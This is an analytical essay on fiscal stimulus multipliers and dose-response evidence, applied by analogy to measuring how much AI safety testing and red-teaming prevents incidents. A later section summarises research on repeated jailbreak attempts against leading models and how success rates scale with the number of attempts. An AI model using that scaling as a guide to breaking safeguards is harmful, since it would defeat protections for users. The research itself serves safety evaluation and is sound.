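Krugman predicted that unemployment would stay high despite the plan, but so did people who thought the plan was useless, so his correct prediction doesn't show that the claim was right. Marglin and Spiegler (2014) recount in *Did the States Pocket the Obama-Stimulus Money?* that the economist Robert Barro dismissed the stimulus before Congress passed it, because he thought government spending would displace private activity. The Stanford economist John Taylor and three colleagues forecast a multiplier averaging 0.5, a third of what Krugman assumed for spending. High unemployment in 2010 was consistent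 with all of these forecasts. In the equation from the previous section, an unemployment rate of 10 per cent could be a baseline of 11.7 minus an effect of 1.7, or a baseline of 10 with no effect.

The multipliers were also inputs to Krugman's calculation, so the calculation could not test them. Nor could it test the shape of the dose-response curve, because it assumed a linear one, in which doubling the money doubles the benefit, and Congress never tried doubling the money. To test the two camps' views against each other, somebody would have had to predict something on which they disagreed, such as how much more the states that received larger grants would spend.

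### Baseline error and effect error

Zandi published a forecast of his own on the same day as Krugman's post. *Economic Analysis in Support of Economic Recovery & Reinvestment Act*, a paper from a committee of the House of Representatives, compared it that month with Romer and Bernstein's. The committee's paper gives these figures for unemployment in late 2010:

| Forecast | Without the plan | With the plan | Effect |
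|---|---|---|---|
| Romer and Bernstein | 8.8% | 7.0% | 1.8 points |
| Zandi | 11% | a bit under 9% | about 2 points |

The forecasters nearly agreed about what the plan would do, and disagreed by more than two points about the economy it would act on. The actual rate at the end of 2010 was about 9.5 per cent, so Romer and Bernstein missed by 2.5 points. Part of that miss may be baseline error, a wrong forecast of what would happen without the plan, and part may be effect error, a wrong forecast of what the plan would change. If B is the true rate without the plan and E the true effect, the two parts add up like this:

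2.5 = (B − 8.8) + (1.8 − E)

If the plan lowered unemployment by as much as Romer and Bernstein expected, E is 1.8, the whole miss is baseline error, and unemployment would have been 11.3 per cent without the plan. If the plan did nothing, effect error accounts for 1.8 points of the miss and baseline error for the other 0.7. So even a critic who thinks the stimulus was useless has to accept that the baseline was too optimistic. To defend the baseline of 8.8 per cent, the critic must argue that the plan raised unemployment by 0.7 points. Some Republicans did say the economy would have recovered faster without the plan, but that is a much stronger claim than saying it failed.

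Zandi's forecast came within about half a point, but this supports his estimate of the plan's effect less than it seems to, because two errors could have nearly cancelled out. If the plan did nothing, his baseline was 1.5 points too high and his estimate of its effect was 2 points too large.

Other evidence suggests that the baseline forecast was far off. The committee's paper warned that even if both teams were right about the plan's effect, unemployment with the plan could follow the path that Obama's advisers expected without it. That is roughly what happened. The paper also noted that the latest jobs figures were already worse than forecasters had assumed. The advisers were not unusually optimistic. Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* (2014) reports that in December 2008 the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected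 unemployment to peak at 8.2 per cent with a stimulus of only about $300 billion.

Over that winter GDP fell at annual rates of 8.9 and then 5.3 per cent, mostly before any stimulus money went out. *Forecasting Models and Sanders Program Controversy*, published by the economic research institute INET, argues that models built on past experience could not predict a fall worse than anything in their data. The plan can't have caused a collapse that began before it, so the GDP figures are the kind of independent evidence about a baseline that the company with ten evaluators needs. They support the view that the economy was weaker than the advisers thought, but they can't show how much the stimulus helped.

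### Taylor's reply: the states saved the money

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Revival of Fiscal Activism in the 2000s*, Taylor (2011) argued that a larger package of the same design would have changed little. He estimated that households spent about 85 cents of each extra dollar of ordinary income but only about 13 cents of each dollar of temporary stimulus payments, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The federal government's extra purchases of goods and services never exceeded 0.21 per cent of GDP.

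State and local governments received far more. Using a regression on data from 1969 to 2011, Taylor estimated that each dollar of stimulus grants reduced their net borrowing by a dollar and left their total spending unchanged. Between 2008 and 2010 they added $171 billion to their financial assets while their debts grew by $53 billion. They also moved money from purchases to transfers such as Medicaid, apparently because states that took the extra Medicaid grants could not tighten eligibility. Taylor estimated that the grants lowered state and local purchases by $85 billion in total, nearly three times the $30 billion increase in federal purchases.

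This argument is about how much stimulus was delivered. Congress announced some $800 billion, but very little of it became extra purchases, and if Taylor is right, a package twice the size would mainly have doubled the savings. He conceded that a programme better designed to raise purchases would be different, though he doubted that any government could pass or run one. The data are therefore evidence against a larger package of the same design, while his case against a better-designed one depends on a political judgement.

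In a blog post, *No, A Bigger Stimulus Would Not Have Worked Either*, Taylor quoted Krugman as agreeing that the Act may not have raised government spending much and that people probably saved most of the tax cuts. Krugman still held that the stimulus was too small. That differs from his January 2009 claim, which assumed that the government would spend all $240 billion a year and that each dollar of tax cuts would add a dollar to output. If neither happened, the effect was well below 1.7 points, and the main problem was that the money did not lead to much new spending. Krugman deserves credit for warning early that the plan was too small, but he did not warn of this problem.

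### What the states would have cut

Taylor's conclusion also depends on a counterfactual. State spending hardly changed while the grants arrived, but that means the states saved the money only if they would have kept spending steady without it. If they would otherwise have made deep cuts, flat spending is a sign that the grants succeeded in preventing them.

Marglin and Spiegler tested this in two ways. They first compared the 50 states in the 2010 budget year and found that each extra dollar of grants was associated with 66 to 69 cents of extra spending, while roughly 30 cents went into the states' finances. If states had simply saved the grants, those that received more per resident would not have increased their spending more. They then used national data over time, as Taylor had, and got a result closer to his, with only about a quarter of each dollar spent. They distrust that method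 because spending and revenue both change slowly, which can make last year's spending seem to determine this year's even when revenue is the real cause.

The comparison of states also has a weakness. Medicaid grants rise with what a state spends on Medicaid, so a worse recession could have increased both a state's spending and its grants without the grants causing the spending. Marglin and Spiegler reply that states spent more because they expected the federal government to pay them back. That is plausible, but a state whose residents had lost their jobs and health insurance would have had to spend more anyway.

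They then asked all 50 state budget offices what they would have done without the money, and 29 answered. All but a few, in states with large oil, gas or coal revenues, said their states could not have kept up their spending without raising taxes or fees. Michigan's office said the state would have had to cut its general fund by about 18 per cent a year, on top of cuts it was already making. Minnesota had used up its reserves. The officials were describing a choice they never had to make, and people who received money may well exaggerate how badly they needed it. But several officials from Republican-run states said the cuts would have been good for their states, so they had no political reason to overstate the stimulus's effect.

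If Marglin and Spiegler are right, larger grants would probably have done more, up to a point. The committee's paper cited an estimate that states faced a combined shortfall of $350 billion over two and a half years, and the Act sent them about $250 billion. Another $100 billion might have prevented further cuts. Beyond that, states would have had fewer cuts to avoid, and Taylor's prediction that they would save the money would be more convincing.

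### Official estimates that could not fail

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on budgets and the economy, had to report regularly on the Act's effects. Its May 2010 edition of *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* estimated that the Act had lowered unemployment in early 2010 by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Estimates like this one were close to what Obama's advisers had forecast, and supporters could easily take them for confirmation.

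But CBO got them by applying multipliers from earlier research to the money that had gone out. In *Stimulus Jobs Count*, Riedl (2010), a critic at the Heritage Foundation, quotes a speech in which CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, said that the office was "essentially repeating the same exercise" and had not made an independent check. When asked whether the count would miss it if the stimulus underperformed, Elmendorf said yes. Riedl pointed out that if the economy had lost 30 million jobs, the same method would have reported a loss of 31.5 million without the stimulus.

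Taylor illustrates the problem with two models. In model A, each unit of stimulus adds 1.5 units to output, and in model B it adds nothing. The government spends 2 units and output falls by 1. An economist who uses model A calculates that output would have fallen by 4 without the stimulus, and one who uses model B calculates that it would have fallen by 1 anyway. Both say that events went as they had predicted. Because each used the result to work out the baseline, neither can also use it to test the stimulus's effect.

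CBO's reports replaced the expected timetable of payments with the actual one, so a slow or blocked programme would have shown up as a smaller effect. But CBO acknowledged in its 2015 edition that nobody can observe the path the economy would have taken without the law, so new data added only limited information. Riedl called the stimulus an "abject failure" because the economy had lost more than three million jobs since the forecast, even though he complained in the same article that there was no counterfactual. Economists have since estimated multipliers from the Act itself by comparing places that got more money with places that got less, and that evidence can count against either side.

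### The larger package of 2021

In March 2021 Congress passed the American Rescue Plan, worth $1.9 trillion, to speed the recovery from the COVID recession. Many of its supporters believed that the 2009 stimulus had been too small and did not want to repeat the mistake. The plan and the about $900 billion that Congress had approved in December 2020 together came to 13 per cent of a year's GDP.

This time it was the critics who compared the plan with the output gap. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, noted during the debate that CBO put the gap at a little over $650 billion, which made the plan about three times as large as the gap it was meant to fill. The Roosevelt Institute's *We Still Need Stimulus* objected that CBO had, without a clear reason, lowered its estimate of what the economy could produce, which made the gap look too small. As in 2009, people had to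 agree on the baseline before they could judge whether the plan was the right size.

Output and unemployment recovered much faster than they had after 2009. Dynan and Elmendorf write in *Fiscal Policy and the Pandemic-Era Surge in US Inflation* (2024) that by the end of 2021 both were almost back to the levels people had expected before the pandemic. Inflation then rose to its highest level in four decades.

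*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2025) used a natural experiment to estimate how much of that inflation the deficits caused. On 5 January 2021 Georgia held two elections that decided which party would control the Senate. Hazell and Hobler collected reports from 20 investment banks and research firms. The median bank gave the Democrats a 50 per cent chance of winning both seats, and expected $900 billion of stimulus if they did and none if they didn't. Their victory therefore raised expected stimulus by $450 billion, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. In the days around the vote, prices in financial markets implied that investors had raised their forecast of the price level two years ahead by 0.39 per cent, which is 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent of GDP. Scaling this to 13 per cent of GDP gives about 2.5 per cent, or a third of the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

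This is much better evidence than a comparison of inflation before and after the law, because supply shortages and oil prices are unlikely to have changed much in those few days. But it is only one event, and a mob stormed the Capitol on 6 January, though Hazell and Hobler find no sign that the riot explains the result. The last step also assumes that the effect they measured for 2.1 per cent of GDP grows in proportion up to 13 per cent. If prices rise faster once factories and workers are fully occupied, as many economists now believe, the larger stimulus raised prices more per dollar than the smaller one would have.

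*Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025), written after Elmendorf left CBO, relies on that kind of curve. The paper simulates replacing Congress's packages with payments to households that rise and fall with unemployment. In the COVID recession, the payments would have begun in May 2020 and cost $1.9 trillion, against the $5.1 trillion that Congress approved. Inflation excluding food and energy would have been 3.5 per cent at the end of 2022 instead of 5.4, and unemployment 4.8 per cent instead of 3.6. But Dynan and Elmendorf set the curve so that stimulus explains about half of the excess inflation, because other research suggested that it did. With a much flatter curve, inflation would still have been 4.6 per cent, and causes other than the stimulus would explain most of the excess.

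The same simulation gives only modest support to those who wanted a larger stimulus in 2009. Payments of $2.8 trillion by 2015, more than twice what Congress approved after the financial crisis, would have lowered unemployment at the end of 2010 from 9.5 per cent to 9.0 per cent. If the multipliers were half as large as Dynan and Elmendorf assume, unemployment would have been 9.7 per cent even with those payments, slightly higher than the actual rate. Dynan and Elmendorf did not test the multipliers, and neither did CBO.

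The 2021 package is evidence against the view that people simply save stimulus money whatever the amount. The banks in Hazell and Hobler's study raised their growth forecasts after the Georgia vote, and Dynan and Wilcox (2026), in *The COVID Era Inflation Surge*, trace American inflation to excess demand that supply could not meet. The package is much weaker evidence about what a larger stimulus would have done in 2009. The 2021 economy was reopening after a pandemic and would have grown quickly anyway, whereas in 2009 households were paying off debts after a housing crash. Congress also changed the mix of measures as well as the amount, relying heavily on cheques to households.

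The next large stimulus package may have a smaller effect on prices and jobs than the last one, even if it is the same size. Sumner argues in *Fiscal Shocks, Inflation and the Lucas Critique* that the Federal Reserve did not offset the 2021 deficits but, having seen the inflation that followed, would now be far more likely to respond to similar deficits by tightening monetary policy.

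## Fiscal multipliers and the effect of a larger dose

Economists could not tell from unemployment after the 2009 stimulus whether Krugman or Taylor was right about the fiscal multiplier. But governments have raised and cut spending many times, and since 2009 economists have used these episodes to estimate the multiplier. A few have also studied whether it changes with the size of the package. The safety director similarly needs to know whether a hundred evaluators would prevent ten times as many incidents as ten would, or more, or fewer.

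### Counting all the spending and all the output

Stimulus programmes can run for years, and output takes time to respond, so a multiplier has to add up both:

cumulative multiplier = total change in output / total change in spending

Suppose a government spends an extra $10 billion in the first quarter of a programme and $20 billion in each of the next three. Output is higher by $8 billion, $16 billion, $18 billion and $14 billion in those four quarters. The cumulative multiplier is the total extra output divided by the total extra spending, 56/70, or 0.8. Dividing the largest quarterly gain in output by the first quarter's extra spending would give 1.8.

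Many economists used to calculate multipliers by dividing peak output by initial spending. In *Ten Years after the Financial Crisis*, a review of the research since 2009, Valerie Ramey (2019) applied several methods to the same American data from 1939 to 2015. Dividing peak output by initial spending gave 2.2, while the cumulative method gave 0.7 to 1. When she dropped a common shortcut for converting percentages into dollars, the range fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Part of the apparent disagreement about multipliers therefore came from how economists calculated them. A company would make the same mistake if it compared the incidents a testing team prevented in its third year with only the first year's salaries.

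### Spending that responds to recessions

Governments tend to spend more when the economy is doing badly, which can make useful spending look harmful. Suppose an extra dollar of spending adds 80 cents to output. In a good year the government spends nothing extra. In a bad year output would fall by $100 billion without extra spending, so the government spends an extra $40 billion and output falls by $68 billion. An economist who compares only the two years sees $40 billion more spending and $68 billion less output, and might conclude that each extra dollar reduces output by $1.70. A regression on many such years can go wrong in the same way. So can a company that sends its evaluators to its riskiest products and then compares incidents across products.

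Economists try to avoid this with an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that changes the dose and has no other connection with the outcome. Foreign wars are the classic example for the United States, because the government raises military spending in response to events abroad, whatever the state of the American economy. If a war leads the government to spend $50 billion more than it otherwise would have, and output is $40 billion higher as a result, the estimate is:

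effect of instrument on output / effect of instrument on spending = 40 / 50 = 0.8

An instrument must change the dose by a detectable amount. Ramey reports that her measure of military news is a weak predictor of spending after 1954. The multiplier estimate divides by the instrument's effect on spending, so when that effect is small and uncertain, the estimate can take almost any value. The instrument must also affect the outcome only through the dose. Wars that destroy factories fail this condition because they also reduce output directly, so the method works badly for countries that have fought on their own soil.

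At the AI company, the security-check backlog that kept evaluators away from eight products could serve as an instrument. If each of those products lost 500 hours of testing and later had two more incidents than the average for the other products, the estimate is that 250 hours of testing prevent one incident. But if the backlog also kept out the engineers who repair flaws, this estimate would include the effect of their work as well as that of testing.

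### National data, models and comparisons of states

One of the three approaches to estimating multipliers that Ramey describes uses national data over time. Economists measure how output changes after military build-ups, or after changes in government spending that past spending, output and taxes did not predict. Firms and households react when a government announces its plans, often several quarters before it spends the money. Ramey found that ignoring this could reverse the estimated effect on consumption.

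Other economists build structural models, which are sets of equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave. They can use these to simulate a policy nobody has tried, such as a stimulus twice the size of the 2009 one, but the result depends on the equations they choose. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2024), in *The Intertemporal Keynesian Cross*, favour models that match how households spread their spending of extra income over time, and these imply larger effects from deficit-financed spending. Ramey (2025), in *Do Temporary Cash Transfers Stimulate the Macroeconomy?*, puts the multipliers in these models at 3 or more if the central bank holds real interest rates constant, and about 1.3 if it raises them in the usual way.

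Ramey found that most estimates of the multiplier for government purchases of goods and services, whether from national data or structural models, lie between 0.6 and 1. A multiplier of 0.8 means that a dollar of purchases raises output by 80 cents because it displaces 20 cents of private activity. Krugman assumed a multiplier of 1.5 for spending in 2009, well above this range, while Taylor and his colleagues forecast 0.5, just below it. Multipliers may be higher when interest rates are near zero, with estimates of about 1.5 for the United States and 1.5 to 2.5 for Japan. The evidence that they are higher in recessions is fragile, since a pioneering study estimated 2.2 but more robust methods generally give 1 or less.

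The remaining approach is to compare states or regions within a country. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson compared US states and regions as military spending rose and fell, and estimated in 2014 that an extra dollar raised local output by about $1.50 relative to other places. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, reviewed studies of this kind, reanalysed the 2009 Act and settled on a multiplier of 1.8. His instruments for the Act included the formulas that set part of each state's Medicaid and transport money. Comparisons like these give economists fifty results from a single event, and Ramey grants that their assumptions are usually more plausible than those behind national estimates. However, they do not measure the effect on the country as a whole.

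### Relative effects and total effects

An economist who compares states fits a line of this form:

change in a state's output = a + b × extra spending in that state

The slope b comes from differences between states. The constant a captures the effect of everything that affected all states alike, including the recession, the Federal Reserve's interest rates and the prospect of higher federal taxes. If the stimulus caused some of those changes, that part of its effect is counted in a and not in b.

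The constant can also absorb spillovers. Suppose residents of each state buy goods from all the others, so that every dollar of average spending per state also adds c dollars to every state's output. This addition is the same in every state, so it goes into the constant, and the economist estimates b even though the national multiplier is b + c.

The same thing can happen with AI labs. Suppose two labs each have 20 serious incidents a year, and lab A hires extra safety staff who turn down risky work. Some customers take that work to lab B. Incidents fall by 6 at lab A, to 14, and rise by 4 at lab B, to 24. A researcher who uses lab B as the comparison credits the new staff with preventing 10 incidents, but the combined total fell only from 40 to 38, a net reduction of 2.

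A spillover can also hide a success. If lab A's staff had published the flaws they found and lab B had fixed them, incidents might have fallen by 6 at lab A and by 4 at lab B. Comparing the labs would then show a reduction of 2 when the true total was 10. Researchers can correct both mistakes by counting incidents everywhere the effect could reach. Even the right total doesn't show what would happen if both labs hired extra staff, which is what a regulator would want to know. The risky work might then have nowhere to go, or it might move to a third lab whose incidents nobody is counting.

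*The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers* (2024, revised 2026), a study of Brazil's Bolsa Família programme, labels its estimate a "relative multiplier". A state that receives extra transfers worth 1 per cent of GDP grows 2 to 3 percentage points more than other states. Brazil as a whole may have gained more or less than that.

Chodorow-Reich argues that, under certain conditions, the state comparisons give a rough lower bound for the national multiplier. If the central bank does not respond to the stimulus, the main spillover is probably spending on goods from other states, which raises output there and narrows the gap between states. He concludes that the national multiplier under those conditions is 1.7 or above.

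Ramey reworked his figures for the 2009 Act and got a much lower estimate. His preferred estimate was 2.01 job-years for each $100,000, but it gave North Dakota the same weight as California. When Ramey weighted the states by population, it fell to 1.15. She also pointed out that state and local spending had risen by more than a dollar for each dollar of the Act's money, contrary to Taylor's claim that the states saved it. When she counted spending by all levels of government, the estimate fell to 0.89, or an output multiplier of about 0.9.

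But the new estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to almost 1.8. A few large states dominate the estimate, and the formulas that predict the Act's grants well predict total spending poorly. Ramey concluded that the evidence for a larger national multiplier in 2009 is "at best weak". That seems fair, but her figures are not strong evidence that the multiplier was small.

### Checking a claimed effect against history

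Studies of individual households have a similar weakness. In 2008 the US government sent out $100 billion in tax rebates, about $1,000 for the average recipient. Economists compared households that received the money at different times and estimated that people spent 50 to 90 cents of each dollar within three to six months. Many concluded that rebates were a powerful stimulus.

Ramey and two colleagues tested the household estimates by using them to calculate how much spending the rebates had caused, then subtracting that from what Americans actually spent. The result was what Americans would have spent without the rebates if the estimates were right. In this counterfactual, consumption collapsed in the summer of 2008 and then mostly recovered in the autumn, even though the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. Spending on new motor vehicles fell by 85 per cent (Ramey 2026,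 *The Micro and Macro Effects of Government Household Transfers*). Even the most pessimistic forecast they could construct was much less severe, and it implied a multiplier of no more than 0.2.

They then looked for the error. Newer statistical methods lowered the household estimate to 30 cents per dollar, all of it spent on motor vehicles. Some households bought cars because of the rebate, but the relative price of vehicles rose by about 1 per cent as the rebates arrived, which led others to postpone buying. Lab A's success similarly raised the number of incidents at lab B.

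Ramey found a similar conflict in Singapore, where the government made large payments to citizens around the elections of 2001, 2006 and 2011. A study of 180,000 bank customers compared citizens with foreigners, who were ineligible, and estimated that citizens spent 80 cents of each dollar in 2011. But in the national data, consumption did not rise after the payments, and saving rose by about as much as the government had paid out. Ramey has since reported some evidence that people spent part of the money in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singapore's statisticians would not have counted it. She also concluded that the American rebates of 2001 and Australia's payments during the financial crisis provided little or no stimulus.

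This method depends on knowing roughly what outcomes would have been plausible without the policy. Ramey left out the much larger COVID payments because lockdowns, vaccines and supply shortages made that hard to judge. The method also requires a policy large enough to have a visible effect on national data.

A company can apply the same check to its safety director's claims. Suppose it had 41 incidents this year, and the director says that its ten evaluators prevent 60 a year. Without them, it would have had 101. If it has never logged more than 45 in a year, and neither its product nor the number of users has changed much, the claim is almost certainly too high, however good the director's other evidence looks. The check can't show whether the evaluators prevented five incidents or none, because either claim would pass.

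### Does the multiplier change with the size of the package?

Krugman's calculation assumed a linear dose-response curve, but Brinca, Faria-e-Castro and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonlinear Effects of Fiscal Policy*, find that larger increases in government purchases have larger effects per dollar. They took American data from 1951 to 2015, used the spending that past data did not predict, and added the square of each change to the usual regression, so that the effect per dollar could vary with size. These are their cumulative multipliers:

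| Initial change in purchases, as a share of GDP | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 1.5% | −1.16 | 0.87 |
| Very small change | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Increase of 0.5% | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Increase of 1.5% | 2.75 | 1.38 |

On the one-year figures, a government that tripled its extra spending, moving from the third row to the fourth, would raise output by more than five times as much. Most of this advantage is gone after three years. In a second data set, from 15 developed countries, Brinca and colleagues found that larger austerity programmes reduced output less per dollar. The immediate multiplier for a programme worth 1.5 per cent of GDP was 28 per cent smaller than that for a very small one.

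Their explanation is that when a government borrows to buy more, households expect smaller government payments and lower wages in future, so they work more now, and output rises. People who have no savings and cannot borrow more hardly respond, because they are living on whatever they have today. A larger increase in purchases gives households a stronger reason to save, which moves some of them away from this borrowing limit, so they also respond by working more. A large increase therefore produces more extra work per dollar than a small one.

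The evidence for this is unsettled. When Brinca and colleagues used military news to identify changes in spending, the result reversed. Cuts had larger multipliers than increases, though the difference was not statistically significant. They prefer their main measure because military spending typically arrives about two years after the news. But Barnichon and two colleagues also found larger multipliers for cuts, using the same kind of unpredicted spending and a different statistical method.

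The squared term also causes a problem by fitting cuts and increases to a single curve. Cappelletti (2025), in *News on Asymmetric Fiscal Multipliers*, estimates that American multipliers are larger for increases than for cuts. That difference alone could make the regression show the multiplier rising with size, even if large and small increases worked equally well per dollar. To support a claim about larger packages, economists would have to compare large increases with small ones and leave out the cuts.

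For payments to households, the effect per dollar seems to fall with size. *How Small is Small?*, a working paper by Bianchi and Kaplan (2026), starts from the fact that people who are short of cash spend nearly all of a small payment. In a hypothetical group of ten households, two are at their borrowing limit. Those two each spend all of the first $1,000 they receive and 30 cents of each dollar after that, while the other eight always spend 10 cents per dollar. If each household gets $500, the group spends $1,400 of the $5,000, or 28 cents per dollar. If each gets $3,000, the group spends $5,600 of the $30,000, or about 19 cents per dollar. Multiplying the spending from the smaller payment by six would give a prediction of $8,400, which is 50 per cent too high.

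Bianchi and Kaplan simulate a whole economy of such households. *When measuring the effect of large fiscal transfers, there are no shortcuts* (Horwich, 2026) reports that extrapolating from the effect of the first dollar overstates the effect on GDP by 34 per cent when the payments are worth 2 per cent of GDP, or about $3,320 per household, and by 50 per cent when they are worth 5 per cent. In a simpler version without firms or a central bank, Bianchi and Kaplan attribute 93 per cent of the error for a payment of 1 per cent of GDP to households leaving the borrowing limit. They find that extrapolation is accurate only up to a few hundred dollars.

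The total effect still rises with the dose. On Horwich's figures, two and a half times the money would raise output by about 2.2 times as much, so a government could get more stimulus by spending more, at a somewhat higher cost per unit of output. These figures come from a model, though Bianchi and Kaplan fitted it to data on real households. Survey answers support part of it. *'Less is More'* (Andreolli and Surico, 2024) uses an Italian survey that asked people what they would do with windfalls of different sizes. Poorer households would spend a larger share of a small gain, whereas affluent households would spend a larger share of a large one. Andreolli and Surico conclude that, for a fixed budget, small payments to many poor households raise spending more than large payments to a few. A company with 1,000 hours for testing can likewise spend ten hours on each of a hundred features or a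 hundred hours on each of ten, and you can't tell from the total which it chose.

The findings on purchases and payments are compatible. In both models a larger dose moves households away from their borrowing limit. Those households then work more when they expect to be poorer later, which strengthens the effect of purchases, but they spend less of each new dollar, which weakens the effect of payments. The two findings are still in some tension, because purchases also raise people's wages, and by Bianchi and Kaplan's reasoning people should spend a smaller share of those wages as they grow. A larger 2009 Act might therefore have had a larger or smaller effect per dollar, depending on where the extra money went. Federal purchases were such a small part of the Act that they could have been increased substantially, which would have produced the effect Brinca and colleagues describe, if it is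 real.

Very large or repeated payments may even reduce output. Ramey describes an experiment in Seoul with more than 5,000 households, which guaranteed some of them a minimum income for two to three years and withdrew 50 cents of it for each dollar they earned. Employment fell by about 12 per cent and earnings by about 25 per cent. The researchers' preliminary model predicts that a national version would lower GDP by 13 per cent. Part of this effect must be due to the withdrawal rule, which discourages work whatever the size of the payment. In Kenyan villages, by contrast, large cash payments raised output by $2.40 per dollar, and there was little sign that people worked less. An economist who applied the dose-response curve from one of these places to the other could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

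### From stimulus to safety spending

Economists' methods for estimating multipliers are easier to transfer to safety testing than their results, because testing should not be expected to have the same multiplier as a stimulus or a curve of the same shape. A company could define a safety multiplier as the number of serious incidents prevented per thousand hours of testing, with both totaled over several years, and estimate it from changes in testing that had nothing to do with risk. It would then face three problems that are much milder for economists.

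Economists can add haircuts to steel because both have prices, but AI safety has no agreed unit for adding a leaked password to instructions for making a weapon. The choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. If evaluators find flaws at a steady rate but find the worst ones early, a company that counts every flaw will see a straight line, while one that counts only the worst will see the benefit level off. Economists report separate multipliers for purchases, taxes and payments, and a company could likewise report one for each level of severity, as long as it set the levels before seeing the results.

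The comparison would also include only the handful of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Ramey worried that a few large states dominated even an estimate based on fifty. The AI companies also share customers, staff and published research, so a change at one can easily affect the others.

Serious incidents are also rare, which makes it even harder to detect an effect with so few labs. Suppose six labs average five serious incidents a year each, and three of them hire extra staff. With one year of data, the new staff would have to prevent about 12 of the 15 incidents expected at their labs for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With five years of data, they would still have to prevent about two fifths of the expected incidents, and the labs could change nothing else that affected incidents during that time. A smaller benefit could be well worth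 paying for and still go undetected.

Companies can test the effect of a larger dose by experiment, while Congress can't give randomly chosen states ten times as much stimulus to see what happens. A company can give randomly chosen versions of its product ten times as many hours of testing and count the flaws that evaluators find in each.

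## Experiments on red-teaming and testing effort

More red-teaming would have prevented an incident only if the extra effort would have uncovered flaws that the original testers missed and engineers would have fixed them. Whether companies act on what testers find depends largely on staff and authority. The effect of effort on discovery is easier to measure, because testers can count both their attempts and the flaws they find.

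### Common flaws and rare ones

Suppose a flaw appears with probability p each time a tester makes an attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Take an assistant with two flaws, one that appears once in 100 attempts and one that appears once in 100,000.

| Attempts | Chance of finding the common flaw | Chance of finding the rare flaw |
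|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A team that goes from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 will probably find nothing new, and its manager could reasonably conclude that more testing would find little. But if the team continued to 100,000, it would have a 59 per cent chance of finding the rare flaw. Whether the extra testing is worth the money depends on how many people use the assistant. If users make a million similar attempts a year, the rare flaw will appear about ten times.

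Real systems have many flaws, and p varies among them. The chance that any one flaw remains unfound shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over all flaws can shrink much more slowly, because those still unfound are increasingly the ones with a small p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with data on repeated attempts to jailbreak several leading models, meaning to get them to answer requests that their safeguards should block. For each of 159 harmful requests, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially. Averaged over all the requests, it fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to n^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a power law appears when enough requests have a very small p, and worked out how many that takes.

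If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts will only halve the share of flaws still unfound. A team that has missed 40 per cent of the flaws after 100 attempts will have missed 20 per cent after 1,000 and 10 per cent after 10,000. One small model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Every request succeeded on it within the attempts allowed, so no very rare successes remained to slow the average down. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

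A curve of this kind partly supports a director who asks for more testing. More attempts will nearly always find something, but each further halving takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the curve's exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, and in simulations this method had about a tenth of the error of the usual one. A company could therefore run a small pilot and forecast what a large test would find.

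### What a clean test proves

If the true success rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a team whose n attempts all fail can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any success rate above about 3/n.

After 4,000 test attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is about one in 1,300. If users make a million similar attempts a year, up to 750 could still succeed. To bring that limit down to three a year, the company would need a million test attempts without a success.

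The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, accepts that testing offers no formal proof but argues that testers can still estimate the risk that remains. He compares them to ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest. If an ecologist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that the sample has missed. If nearly every species has turned up dozens of times, the survey is close to complete. I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula which, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, came out of their wartime work on German naval ciphers:

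chance that the next attempt finds something new ≈ flaws seen exactly once / attempts so far

Suppose the company's evaluators have made 20,000 attempts, at $5 each, and found 60 different flaws. If 12 of those flaws appeared only once, the next attempt has about a 12 in 20,000 chance of finding a new one. Another 20,000 attempts would find at most about 12 new flaws, at a cost of more than $8,000 each. If 45 of the 60 had appeared only once, the same money could find nearly four times as many new flaws. Only in this second case do the evaluators have a good argument for a bigger budget, even though the amount of testing and the number of flaws found are the same in both. The company can also agree on a maximum price per new flaw beforehand and stop testing when finding one costs more than that. It has to record every repeat sighting, though, because otherwise it can't tell which flaws have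 appeared only once.

Böhme tried the method on a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He ran it for a week on a widely used image-processing library. The library never crashed, so he counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code, which were more common than crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which meant a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, which meant a new path every 15 minutes. Böhme advised continuing at 12 hours and probably stopping at 24. A crash he had not yet seen would have counted as a discovery, so the chance of a discovery was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

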